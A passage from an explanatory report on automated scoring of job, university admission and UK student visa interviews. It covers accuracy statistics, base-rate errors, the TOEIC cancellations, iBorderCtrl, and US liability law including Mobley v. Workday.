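Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026) quotes the company's argument that Congress wrote the Act for "a materially different industry". Eightfold also says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026) argues that vendors build tools and that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to regulate them like reporting agencies. But the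 Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency already includes "evaluating" information, which fairly describes scoring.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, supported the broader reading in 2024 guidance that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green. The withdrawal didn't change the Act. The firm reports that a federal judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss the case on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of September.

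Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act might not cover vendors of interview scores. A vendor that scores only what Dana recorded for one employer has gathered much less about her than Eightfold allegedly gathers about applicants. The Act also exempts information solely about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report, and a vendor could argue that a recorded interview fits that description. Applicants could reply that the vendor evaluates them with a model trained on other people's answers. Under the withdrawn guidance, collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could bring a vendor under the Act.

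HR Examiner's *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't* argues that data privacy laws mostly leave it to people to ask for their data, when they can't know whether it's worth asking. The Fair Credit Reporting Act handles this better because the employer has to act first. If Dana's report included the transcript, she could use a copy to show that the software had turned "agreed" into "argued". Disputing the 3.4 itself would be harder, because the Act lets people challenge inaccurate or incomplete information, and a rating is partly an opinion.

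## Interviews for university admission

Most universities that record interviews still have people judge them. In some cases software only records the answers, in a few it also asks the questions, and vendors now offer software that scores applicants too. Accounts of the practice often don't distinguish between these uses. *How to prepare for the rise of the robot university interview* (Burnett, 2026) lists Caltech among the universities trying out "AI-assessed" interviews, but at Caltech the AI asks the questions and people assess the answers.

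### What universities use

Occidental College in Los Angeles lets applicants send a 90-second video instead of talking to a student or graduate, and says it won't penalize applicants who do neither. Many Japanese universities, including Kyoto and Doshisha, use recorded videos but have not started scoring them with AI, according to Burnett. Business schools such as INSEAD, Oxford's Saïd and Northwestern's Kellogg use a recording platform called Kira Talent, according to GMAC's *How to ace your Kira Talent interview* (2026).

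Recording has benefits that don't depend on automated scoring. Kira Talent's *How Asynchronous Assessment keeps pace with rolling admissions* describes a physical therapy programme where two committee members review every interview. If their scores diverge, a third person can watch the same answers. Applicants have up to ten days to record, and in the second year 96% finished. Only 40% finished in the Monash hiring experiment, probably because people applying for a degree have already invested more in the application. A university can also outsource scoring to people, since Acuity Insights' *Video Interviews* offers company-trained raters.

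Caltech introduced an AI interviewer in autumn 2025. Early applicants who submitted a research project uploaded it to VIVA, a tool from InitialView, and an AI voice questioned them about it on video. Faculty and admissions officers reviewed the recordings. VIVA helped screen about a tenth of recent early applicants, according to *How AI is being used in the college admission process* (Kaleem and Gecker, 2026). According to InitialView's *Viva VIVA!*, the tool costs $22, fee waivers are widely available, and students choose whether to send the video to a college.

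Ashley Pallie, who runs undergraduate admissions at Caltech, said that the university planned to expand its use of AI in 2026. Its public instructions don't show whether it did. Caltech's *First-Year Application Requirements* lists a research paper as an optional extra, but neither that page nor Caltech's *First-Year Application Deadlines* mentions VIVA. The deadlines page gave early applicants until 1 November 2026 to apply and until 6 November to send extra materials. Applicants receive the instructions for those materials through an online portal after the first deadline. If Caltech still uses VIVA, an applicant who relied on these two pages would have learned about it less than a week before the materials were due.

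Software that scores admissions interviews is on sale. One vendor's sample report, for an invented applicant to a master's course in data science, gives her an "overall suitability score" of 82%. The score apparently combines ratings of very different things, such as her academic background and how clearly she speaks. It is not her chance of graduating or the percentage of applicants she outscored. The same report rates her English proficiency at 72 in one section and 88 in another. The vendor says that each university sets its own rubric and makes every decision. Its sales page is not evidence of how many universities rely on the score.

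Virginia Tech scores application essays more cautiously. Two people used to score each essay, but since autumn 2025 an AI model has replaced one of them. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that a second person reads the essay if the model and the remaining reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. A university could use the same rule for interviews, which would catch large disagreements but not mistakes shared by the software and the human scorer.

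### Scoring mini-interviews

Some medical schools use a multiple mini-interview, a series of short stations that each present a scenario to test qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. Each station needs an assessor, so automated scoring could save a lot of work.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* tested language models on 1,001 answers from online mini-interviews for healthcare courses. Applicants described how they would console a grieving friend, cope with a professional setback, help a vulnerable person in a public dispute or resolve a conflict in a team. Human assessors watched the videos and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several criteria. The models' task was to reproduce the ratings on nine of these criteria from automatic transcripts. The researchers left out a tenth, nonverbal communication.

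They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (κ). This squares the difference between two scores, so a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one, and compares the result with chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected if the scores were shuffled among applicants)

Suppose an assessor gives three applicants 4, 5 and 6, and the model gives them 5, 5 and 6. The average squared difference is 1/3. Pairing each of the assessor's scores with each of the model's gives an average squared difference of 1, so κ is 1 − (1/3)/1, or about 0.67. A κ of 1 means that the scores always match, and 0 means that they match no better than if the model's scores were shuffled among the applicants.

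The study's main result is that average κ rose from 0.32 with the best model the researchers trained on the assessors' ratings to 0.62 with Llama 4 Maverick, a general model from Meta that they prompted without such training. But the trained model was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompting method from the effect of model size.

Comparing results from the same model is a fairer test of the method. On the question about the grieving friend, an older but very large Llama model reached 0.22 with instructions alone and 0.36 when it was also given a weak, a middling and a strong answer as examples. It reached 0.53 when the researchers also tidied the transcript and had the model score each criterion separately. They made these last two changes together, so it isn't clear which helped more.

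Results also varied by model. With the full method, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.62 across the four scenarios, but GPT-5 averaged only 0.43. Both models are now old, and the researchers developed their prompts on a Llama model, which may have put other models at a disadvantage.

The models look less accurate when judged by the size of their errors than by κ. Ratings of 4, 5 or 6 made up 85% of the total, partly because the applicants had already passed a first screening. Giving everyone the average rating would therefore produce an average squared error of only about 1.1. Llama 4 Maverick's error was 0.87, about a fifth smaller, but GPT-5's was 1.25 and Gemini's was 1.28. In the most complicated scenario, the public dispute, even Llama 4 Maverick did worse than giving everyone the average rating.

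A constant guess can't separate applicants and has a κ of zero, so the models did detect real differences. But a school that switched from assessors to one of these models would first need to adjust its cutoff, as an employer would after changing models.

The researchers describe the method as comparable in reliability to human experts, but their evidence comes from school essays. On two sets of essays, the model's agreement with human ratings was 0.64 and 0.66, while two human raters agreed with each other at 0.62 and 0.53. The study doesn't report how well human raters agreed on the interviews, so it can't show whether the model's 0.62 there is close to human agreement. The assessors also saw each applicant's face and heard their voice, which may have influenced ratings that the model had to predict from words alone. The researchers intend the system to support interviewers, not replace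 them.

### Why admissions scores are hard to check

An automated score can agree with assessors who are wrong. Employers can try to test a score's predictive validity against job performance, but universities mostly have only grades and graduation to compare it with. A medical student can excel in anatomy exams and be bad at comforting people. A score for empathy could therefore be accurate but fail to predict grades, or predict them well because it measures fluency instead. Patients' and colleagues' opinions years later would be a better test, but by then the university would probably be using a different model.

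Applerouth's *AI Will Soon Be Reading Your College Admissions Essays* describes a study in which admissions officers scored 3,000 essays for seven qualities, including teamwork and leadership. A model trained on their scores then rated 300,000 essays from the 2008–09 admissions year. Students whose essays scored well for leadership were more likely to graduate within six years. This suggests the scores contain useful information, but it doesn't establish that they measure leadership. Students from schools with many clubs have more leadership roles to write about, and may also have more money and support to finish a degree.

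A university also never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Caltech admits under 5% of applicants, so it lacks this information for over 95% of them. These missing outcomes can make a useful score look worthless.

Suppose a university adds an interview score, X, to a score for academic record, A, and admits the top 5% on the total. The two scores are unrelated among applicants, follow bell curves and spread equally widely. An applicant with a weak interview gets in only with an outstanding record, and the reverse is also true. Among those admitted, the variance of X + A falls to about 14% of what it was, while the variance of X − A stays the same. The correlation between interview and record becomes

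(0.14 − 1) / (0.14 + 1) ≈ −0.75

Now suppose that, if everyone were admitted, later grades would correlate 0.5 with the record and 0.3 with the interview. Among the students actually admitted, the interview's correlation with grades would be about −0.07. Because students with better interviews would get slightly worse grades, the university might drop an interview that was helping it choose. Tracking rejected applicants' grades at the universities they attended would help, although grades from different universities are hard to compare.

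Universities can lack good evidence even about familiar measures such as SAT scores. By early 2024, more than 140 of Caltech's roughly 300 professors had signed a petition calling for a committee to evaluate admissions and gather data. The petition offered anecdotes, but no statistics, about students being less well prepared. A study of how well SAT scores predicted success at Caltech was still in progress, according to The California Tech's *President, Provost, VPSA Convene Faculty Advisory Committee on Undergraduate Admissions Policy* (2024).

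Universities also choose a whole class, so the value of one applicant depends on who else is admitted. A physics department may want some students who love building instruments, even if the theorists interview better. Ranking everyone by a single suitability percentage could fill the class with people who have the same strengths. Rejecting someone who scored higher than an admitted student therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, which makes errors harder to find.

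### Whether the applicant did the work

Caltech's interviews address a narrower question than empathy or suitability. Many companies now sell research opportunities to high-school students, and InitialView argues that admissions offices can't easily tell what the resulting projects are worth. It also considers application essays nearly useless now that ChatGPT can write them. VIVA takes its name from the viva voce, an oral examination in which students defend their work. The case for it rests on three premises:

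1. Students who did the research can answer detailed questions about it.
2. Students who didn't do it mostly can't.
3. Reviewers can tell the difference.

The third premise is plausible at Caltech, where faculty watch the recordings, but it would be less plausible if software judged them. In the study Melancon describes, the AI system scored job seekers who exaggerated as highly as honest ones.

The first premise is false for some nervous students. One of Burnett's students found a recorded interview stressful because nobody reacted to her answers, although another found it easier to concentrate without an interviewer's mannerisms. InitialView says most students who struggle with VIVA don't send the video. A college that treats a missing video as a sign of dishonesty would therefore punish some students who did the work but froze on camera.

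A good interview about a research paper is strong evidence that the student understands it, but weaker evidence that they did the research, because students can be coached. A company that sells a research project can also sell practice questions about it, and a student who has studied someone else's paper closely may do very well in the interview.

Even so, questions about a particular paper are harder to prepare for than a standard video. Spark Admissions' *College Video Introductions* (2026) offers to help applicants script and film their introductions, and Burnett has seen recordings in which the script is reflected in the applicant's eyes. A script is much less useful when applicants don't know the questions in advance, though they could still have a language model listen and suggest answers.

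Gecker reports that Pallie also wants to know whether there is "a level of joy around your project". Joy is different from understanding, and a reserved student may feel plenty of joy without showing it on video. Reviewers could reduce this problem by recording their judgments of joy and understanding separately and giving more weight to the answers about the research.

Equipment and language can also affect the result. Burnett advises students to check their sound and camera position, which is easier with a good laptop and a quiet room. Caltech already requires an English test from many international applicants, so its reviewers have little reason to count fluency again in an interview about research.

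A wrong judgment could have serious consequences. Caltech may withdraw an offer over false claims, and its *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* allows the same penalty for breaking its rules on applicants' use of AI. A hesitant interview might justify asking the student's research supervisor what the student did, but it is poor evidence of cheating.

### The House committee's inquiry

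Nobody has reliable figures on how many American universities use AI in admissions. On 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, to look into it. In a letter to the head of the GAO, the committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, asked:

- how colleges use AI to select students and award their own scholarships, and how widespread this is
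- how they make sure that the results are accurate and treat applicants impartially
- how selected colleges identify and deal with applicants' use of AI, and how effective they have found this to be

Walberg notes that AI may help colleges handle growing numbers of applications. The Common Application, a shared application platform, reported 9.4 million first-year applications in 2025–26, 5% more than the year before. Walberg mentions AI tools that review essays, transcripts and recommendation letters, but not interviews. His first question is broad enough to include interviews, though the GAO could easily leave them out.

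He also writes that some colleges reportedly use AI to make final admissions decisions, or are considering it, but he cites no source. The colleges in Gecker's report say they don't rely on AI for decisions. The GAO could use the second question to test such assurances by asking how often reviewers overrule the software and whether anyone reviews the applicants it gives low ratings.

The request imposes no new duties on universities. Walberg said he hoped the GAO's work would help determine whether Congress should act (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*).

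## Interviews for visas

Staff use a credibility interview to judge whether an applicant really means to study. This is harder to observe than whether a student did a piece of research, which Caltech's software helps staff find out. Someone applying to a British university from abroad may face two credibility interviews. The university holds the first before it issues a Confirmation of Acceptance for Studies (CAS), the electronic record of sponsorship that every student visa application needs. UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that decides the application, may then hold its own, even if the applicant passed the first.

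### The 5% limit

Since 1 June 2026, a university applying for its yearly compliance assessment must have a visa refusal rate below 5%, according to the Home Office's *Student sponsor compliance (accessible)* (2026). The limit used to be 10%. A university that fails for the first time normally gets a public red rating, an action plan lasting at least a year, a cut of at least 10% in the number of students it can sponsor, and a final warning. If it gets another red rating in its next five assessments, UKVI will normally move to revoke its licence.

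Even a careful university can break the limit by chance. If each of its 200 applicants has a 4% risk of refusal, it has about a 28% chance of reaching the ten refusals that break the limit. The national refusal rate in 2025 was 4.1%, the highest since 2016, according to Times Higher Education's *International master’s students on the up but visa refusals rise* (2026). Dickinson's *Who pays the price when universities cancel offers to protect refusal rates?* (2026) reports that refusals doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. He cites data from Enroly suggesting that almost half of universities are over the new limit, though Enroly sells universities the software they use to screen applicants.

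A university can also protect its refusal rate by withdrawing a CAS before UKVI decides, because the case then drops out of the calculation. In the first half of 2026, 10.5% of study visa applications ended in withdrawal, up from 2.3% a year earlier. For applicants from Pakistan, the figure was 40.9%. According to Dickinson, universities told the *Financial Times* that revoked offers were the main cause.

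### Who judges the recordings

Many universities record their interviews on CAS Shield, Enroly's platform. Liverpool John Moores University (LJMU) requires applicants from 13 countries, including India, Nigeria and Nepal, to pay at least £1,000 of their deposit and then take an interview. According to LJMU's *Pre-CAS interviews*, the applicant shows a passport to the camera and spends 20 to 25 minutes answering randomly chosen questions about the course, money, accommodation and future plans. The university reviews the recording and normally replies within four working days. Brunel University London (2024) also selects applicants for interview by country.

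When an interview is called "automated", often only the recording is automated. The University of Essex's *Student route* calls its CAS Shield interview automated, but staff watch it and make the final assessment. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Pre-CAS readiness check*, academics review the answers. At Abertay University, the admissions team or a panel reviews them. UWE Bristol reviews the answers together with the rest of the application, according to its *Pre-CAS (credibility) interviews*, and in some regions its staff hold live interviews instead.

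There is little evidence that any British university lets software score the answers. Burnett names Surrey and East London as using AI "to assist with visa-related issues", which could equally mean scoring answers or checking documents or identities. In Kira Talent's undated account of its work with Surrey, the platform sends each recording to a member of staff, who watches and scores it. Surrey may have added AI since then. Burnett gives no further detail about East London.

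Vendors sell scoring for this purpose. Interviewer.AI's *AI Admissions Interviews for Australian Universities* offers interviews led by an avatar, followed by scorecards and recommendations. Universities can use these in the Genuine Student assessment, Australia's equivalent check. The company promises that staff make every decision.

UKVI staff normally conduct interviews by video link, according to the University of Bristol's *Credibility interviews, document verification and refusals*. The published parts of the Home Office's guidance leave the judgment to caseworkers, but the department withholds some passages on interviews.

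However, software has helped to choose whom to interview. The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023) describes a simple algorithm that compares each student application with lists of risk profiles and contact details used in earlier frauds. A profile might combine a nationality, a course and a visa application centre. A match can lead to extra checks, including an interview. The Home Office doesn't regard this as automated decision-making, and caseworkers must not treat the routing as evidence against the applicant. But being interviewed puts applicants at serious risk of refusal, as recent cases show.

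### What "genuine" means

Caseworkers must decide "on the balance of probability" whether an applicant is a genuine student. The Home Office's guidance for these decisions, *Student and Child Student* (August 2026 version), lists factors that include past visas, gaps in education, knowledge of the course, the source of the money, English ability and plans after graduation.

An applicant's money and English help to show whether they could finish the course, and knowledge of the modules shows that they have prepared, but none of these settles what they intend to do. A rich, well-briefed applicant may plan to skip classes to work, while an 18-year-old who gives vague answers may simply want a degree. Essex asks separately whether applicants are "genuine", meaning that they are coming to study, and "credible", meaning that they have the ability and means to succeed. Software that gave one score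 for both would not show which test an applicant had failed.

Many people also have mixed motives, wanting both a British degree and a few years of British wages. The guidance lets caseworkers consider whether easy access to work was a deciding factor, but it also accepts that a student may lawfully plan to switch to another visa. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the motive must be study, and data about applicants cannot settle that question.

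To train a scoring model, a developer would need past cases labelled genuine or not. Course completion is one possible label, but universities have it only for people who got in, and a student who drops out because of illness was still genuine. A later asylum claim doesn't reliably show that an applicant wasn't genuine either, since a war may have started in their home country after the interview.

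A scoring model could be trained to predict Home Office refusals, which is attractive because refusals arrive quickly and universities are trying to avoid them. *What's going on inside UKVI? (redux)* (Salmon, 2026) describes reports of applicants failing because they did not know the year their university was founded, or being criticised for not knowing the weather in other countries where they might have studied. A model trained on such refusals would mark people down for the same gaps. Universities might still buy it, since their licences depend on refusals whether or not the refusals are right.

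Preparation makes it even harder to measure whether an applicant is genuine. Universities tell applicants which topics to expect but warn them against rehearsed answers, which LJMU considers easy to spot. But a nervous applicant with limited English has good reason to memorise a few sentences, and may sound less genuine than a fluent applicant who is lying. Accents and transcription errors could also lower an automated score, as in job interviews.

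### When most of the people flagged are genuine

Suppose "genuine" had a clear meaning and a test for it were right 90% of the time for both genuine and non-genuine applicants. A university gives the test to 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom are not genuine.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not genuine | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

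The share of flagged applicants who are genuine is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68

So 68% of the people flagged did nothing wrong, although the test is 90% accurate. Genuine applicants so outnumber the rest that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the others. For most flags to be right, the test would have to flag fewer than 4.7% of genuine applicants.

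The university could still be pleased with this test. If it rejects everyone flagged, only 50 of the remaining 8,600 applicants are not genuine. If the Home Office refuses exactly those 50, the refusal rate falls from 5%, which breaks the limit, to 0.6%. The 950 genuine students rejected by mistake lose their places and the university loses their fees, but the refusal rate does not include them.

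A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the flagged applicants take another test, equally accurate and with independent errors. It flags 405 of the 450 who are not genuine and 95 of the 950 who are, so only 19% of those flagged twice are genuine. However, another 45 people who are not genuine get through. A live conversation is a better second check than another recording on the same webcam, scored by the same software, which will probably repeat many of the first test's errors.

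The share of genuine people among those flagged also depends on who takes the test. UKVI doesn't interview everyone. Of the 11,415 interviews it held between May and October 2026, caseworkers judged 9,043, or 79%, not credible, according to Kennedy (2026), in *UKVI rejects 80% of students called to interview as visa refusals surge*. If p is the share of interviewees who are not genuine, a test that is 90% accurate for both groups flags

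0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

of them. To reach 79%, p must be about 86%. UKVI would have to be extremely good at choosing whom to interview. For Nepalese applicants, caseworkers judged 92% not credible, which such a test could hardly produce at all, because it would flag only 90% even if every interviewee were an impostor. Either the interviewers catch nearly everyone who isn't genuine, or they also fail a large share of those who are.

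The refusal rate used to be much lower. In the mid-2010s, UKVI held nearly 250,000 credibility interviews in two years and refused 9% of applicants on average, according to Times Higher Education. The rate could have risen because UKVI interviewed fewer, riskier people or because it applied a stricter standard, but these figures don't show which.

### Lie detection at the border

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project on software meant to detect insincerity, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before their journey, travellers answered an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam, and the software analysed tiny movements of the face for signs of lying. The result contributed to a risk score for the human guard.

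In an early laboratory test with 32 participants, some of whom were told to lie, the software was right about 75% of the time. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be below 60% or close to 90%. Lying about the contents of a suitcase in a laboratory is also unlike facing a real border guard. Even at 75% accuracy, the software would flag 2,750 of the 10,000 applicants in the example, and 86% of those flagged would be genuine. When a journalist tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019, it classed four of her 16 honest answers as lies.

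Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, requested the iBorderCtrl project's documents and sued when the EU's research agency withheld most of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. The agency had to reconsider releasing material about the ethics and legality of such technology in general, but could withhold details of iBorderCtrl as the developers' commercial secrets. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal in September 2023, so the public had no right to see the full assessment of this publicly funded lie detector. The EU never put the system into regular use, and its AI Act now classes lie detectors for migration control as high-risk.

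### The TOEIC cancellations

Britain's own precedent involved a much better-defined question, whether the same voice appeared under more than one name. In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* filmed organised cheating at UK centres that offered TOEIC, an English test that students used for visa applications. Stand-ins sat the speaking test for paying candidates. ETS, which owned TOEIC, then searched its recordings with software that found possible matches, and two trained listeners checked each one. If both agreed, ETS classed the result as invalid. It classed many other results as questionable because they came from centres with a lot of invalid ones.

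ETS judged 58% of about 58,000 British tests invalid and another 39% questionable. The Home Office cancelled or refused a huge number of visas, and thousands of people left the country. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that the department had begun cancelling and refusing visas without getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. By then more than 3,500 people had won appeals.

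The cheating was real and widespread, and the voice matching may have been quite accurate. An expert for the Home Office later estimated the rate of false matches at below 1%. But a 1% rate would wrongly match 300 people out of, say, 30,000 honest candidates. A correct match proves only that the same voice is on two recordings. If a test centre had attached the wrong file to a candidate's name, she could lose her visa over a recording she had never made, and listening again would only confirm the match.

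Judges disagreed about the strength of the evidence. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found "multiple frailties" in it, but in 2022 it considered the evidence strong enough to support a finding of cheating against most candidates unless they had a good answer. Many students had little chance to give one, because at first they could appeal only after leaving the UK. The Home Office's August 2026 guidance still contains an exception for people since cleared of cheating on the test.

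The human check did not prevent this. The listeners could correct the software's mistakes about voices, but nobody checked the records behind each match before the Home Office acted on it.

### A native speaker who failed

Software has scored spoken English for visas for over a decade. Britain and Australia accept the Pearson Test of English, in which candidates repeat sentences, describe pictures and read aloud to a computer. In 2017 an Irish veterinarian with two university degrees, whose first language was English, took the test to apply for permanent residence in Australia. Her speech was scored by software alone, and she got 74 for speaking when she needed 79.

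Pearson denied any fault in the scoring and pointed out that Australia had set a very high standard. This is only a partial defence, because every test has some error and a pass mark near the top of the scale leaves little room for it. If a single score typically differs from a person's true level by four points, someone whose true level is 83 will score below 79 about one time in six.

One failure is not enough to establish how often the software errs. An inexpensive check would be to give the spoken English test to several hundred native speakers with different accents and count how many reach the required score. Developers can do this because they know roughly how native speakers should score. They can't check a credibility score the same way, because nobody can assemble several hundred applicants whose intentions are certain.

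### The case for automation

The flaws of human credibility interviews make automation attractive. The Home Office describes refusals on credibility grounds as "subjective". The UK Council for International Student Affairs (UKCISA), which represents universities and colleges on these matters, has collected complaints of contradictory standards, and Salmon reports that some refusals look copied from letters to other applicants. Software could ask everyone comparable questions and apply one rubric. The guidance forbids refusing someone for not knowing bus routes, and a program could follow such a rule every time. But a rubric that gave points for knowing the university's founding year would repeat the same error for every applicant.

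The government also has a stake in these interviews. Asylum claims by people on work, study and tourist visas more than tripled under the previous government, and the Home Office's *Crackdown on legal visa abuse stems surge in asylum claims* attributes a 10% fall in claims by students to measures including a record number of credibility interviews. The fall doesn't show that the interviews picked out the right people, because refusing applicants at random would also reduce claims.

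Speed is a weaker argument for automated scoring than for recording interviews. Surrey used to spend 45 minutes interviewing each applicant over Zoom, about 600 hours a cycle. Kira Talent reports that recorded interviews cut this to 15 minutes and saved 375 hours. Staff still watched the answers, so automated scoring could save at most the remaining 225 hours, about six weeks of one person's work. A university with far more interviews would save more time.

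The strongest case for using software is to detect fraud. Whether the person on camera is the applicant has a definite answer, and software may pick up traces of editing that a tired reviewer would miss. *Deepfaking emerges as "growing reality" in student interviews* (The PIE News, 2025) reports that Enroly found outright deception in 1.3% of about 20,000 interviews for the January 2025 intake. Applicants lip-synced to someone else's voice in 0.6% of interviews. Another 0.15%, or about 30 people, attempted deepfakes, in which software imitates a person's face or voice. The true numbers may be higher, because Enroly could count only the cases it caught.

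Because deepfakes are rare, even an accurate detector would still flag more honest applicants than fraudulent ones. A detector that caught 27 of those 30 deepfakes and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 200 honest people. A university that rejected everyone flagged would do great harm, but one that phoned all 227 for a short live conversation could clear most of the honest ones in a few days.

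### Challenging the result

Applicants who fail a university's interview have few options, which vary by university. Essex may invite them to make a second recording, and LJMU allows borderline applicants one resit. The University of Sunderland allows a resit only for technical problems, according to its *Credibility interview*. Abertay University tells unsuccessful applicants the result "but not necessarily why". Brunel's policy has a section on appeals.

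The Home Office has to give applicants more of an explanation. A caseworker must normally interview an applicant before refusing them as not genuine, and must give detailed reasons that match the transcript. The applicant can then ask for an administrative review, which the minister Mike Tapp pointed to in an answer to Parliament in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2026)). But an applicant who wants to argue that the caseworker misread an answer needs the transcript, and UKCISA calls the process for getting it "lengthy and complicated".

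Universities can't easily contest these decisions either. When UKVI assesses a university, it won't reconsider individual refusals, and it excludes a refusal from the university's refusal rate only if administrative review overturned it, according to The PIE News' *Home Office issues amendment after The PIE reports on BCA blind spot* (2026). In November 2026 university leaders called for a formal inspection of the Home Office over the rise in refusals, according to PoliticsHome's *Universities Ask Watchdog To Investigate Home Office Over Student Visa Refusals* (2026).

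Applicants whose university withdraws sponsorship before UKVI decides are in the weakest position. Dickinson describes a woman who had taken out a bank loan, applied for her visa and given her fingerprints when the university cancelled her CAS because it thought UKVI might refuse her. It gave no further reason and stopped answering emails. The withdrawal spared her a refusal on her record, which could count against later applications, but it also meant that no caseworker had to give reasons and she had no decision to submit for review.

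## Who answers for a wrong or unfair score

The woman whose university cancelled her sponsorship had nobody to complain to, although the university and UKVI both had a part in what happened. Scoring software adds a third party, the vendor.

Whoever is accountable for a score owes the person scored reasons for the result, a correction if it is wrong, and compensation for any harm a mistake causes. That person may get none of these when responsibility is split between the vendor of the scoring system, the organization using it, and whoever signs the decision. For example, speech recognition could transcribe Dana's "agreed" as "argued", lowering her score to just below the cutoff, and a recruiter could then sign off a list of 121 rejections that includes hers.

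- **Reasons.** The vendor could explain the score but has no dealings with Dana. The employer knows where it set the cutoff, but not that one wrong word put her below it. The recruiter knows only that her name is on the list.
- **Correction.** The vendor can fix the transcript but can't reopen the vacancy. The employer can reopen it but has no reason to suspect an error. Dana would spot the mistake at once, but nobody shows her the transcript.
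- **Cost.** The vendor's contract may limit what it owes the employer, and the employer loses only a good worker it never knew about. Dana loses the job.

When many people contribute to a computer system, each can truthfully say that they were not the only cause of any harm it does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

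Even when an organisation pays, the money may not reach the people harmed. After the TOEIC cancellations, ETS paid the Home Office about £1.6 million to settle the department's claim. Students the Home Office had wrongly accused had to bring their own cases.

### When unequal results are illegal

US law has a detailed method for deciding when an employer is liable for a hiring test that disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court recognised these disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote the method into Title VII in 1991.

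The applicants first identify a specific practice, such as an interview score with a cutoff, and show that it causes an unequal effect. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take the interview, and 100 from one group and 78 from the other pass. The impact ratio is 0.78, which is below four-fifths. But the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, and courts commonly look for two or more before they rule out chance. With 2,000 people in each group and the same pass rates, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors.

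The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Showing that the scores closely match trained raters' grades isn't enough, because those grades may have little to do with the job. HireVue's correlation of 0.24 with performance is better evidence, but it comes from five organisations whose jobs may differ from the employer's.

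Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with a less unequal effect. For an employer that scores faces, scoring only words may be such an alternative, since Booth and colleagues found that it lost almost no accuracy and seemed to select women and men more evenly.

A successful claim under Title VII can bring back pay, a job offer or an order to change the practice. Damages for distress or to punish the employer are available only if the discrimination was intentional.

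The method also doesn't address errors unrelated to a protected group. If Dana is a native speaker whose microphone crackled, an American employer can generally reject her because of a bad transcript without breaking discrimination law. Disabled applicants have a stronger position. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers tests that screen out an individual because of a disability, so one applicant can bring a claim without group statistics.

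#### The federal retreat

The statutes haven't changed, but the federal government has largely stopped using them against unintended discrimination. In early 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination, HR Dive reports. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. It also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

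Job applicants can still sue, but they now have to pay for investigations that the EEOC might have carried out. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expected more private suits and more complaints to state agencies. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a new complaint asking a California state agency to investigate a Criteria Corporation test in which applicants interpret facial expressions. ACLU (2026) argues that the test resembles diagnostic tests for autism.

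University applicants lose more from the retreat. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't use it to sue over disparate impact. Only the government can enforce rules against such unintended effects, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

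### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on whether a vendor can be liable concerns software that screens applications, not interviews. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Workday replies that its technology evaluates qualifications, not race, age or disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). That would be a good defense against a charge of deliberate discrimination, but a disparate-impact claim concerns the results of the screening.

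Workday also argues that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates traditional hiring functions to it, including rejecting applicants. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. The law firm Seyfarth explains that suppliers of spreadsheets and email systems aren't agents, because employers delegate no responsibility to them.

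By this reasoning, a company that only records interviews is much like an email provider. A vendor whose software scores the answers and automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff is much closer to Workday as Mobley describes it. A vendor that supplies scores to recruiters who watch every recording is somewhere in between, and no ruling in the case settles which of the two it should be treated like.

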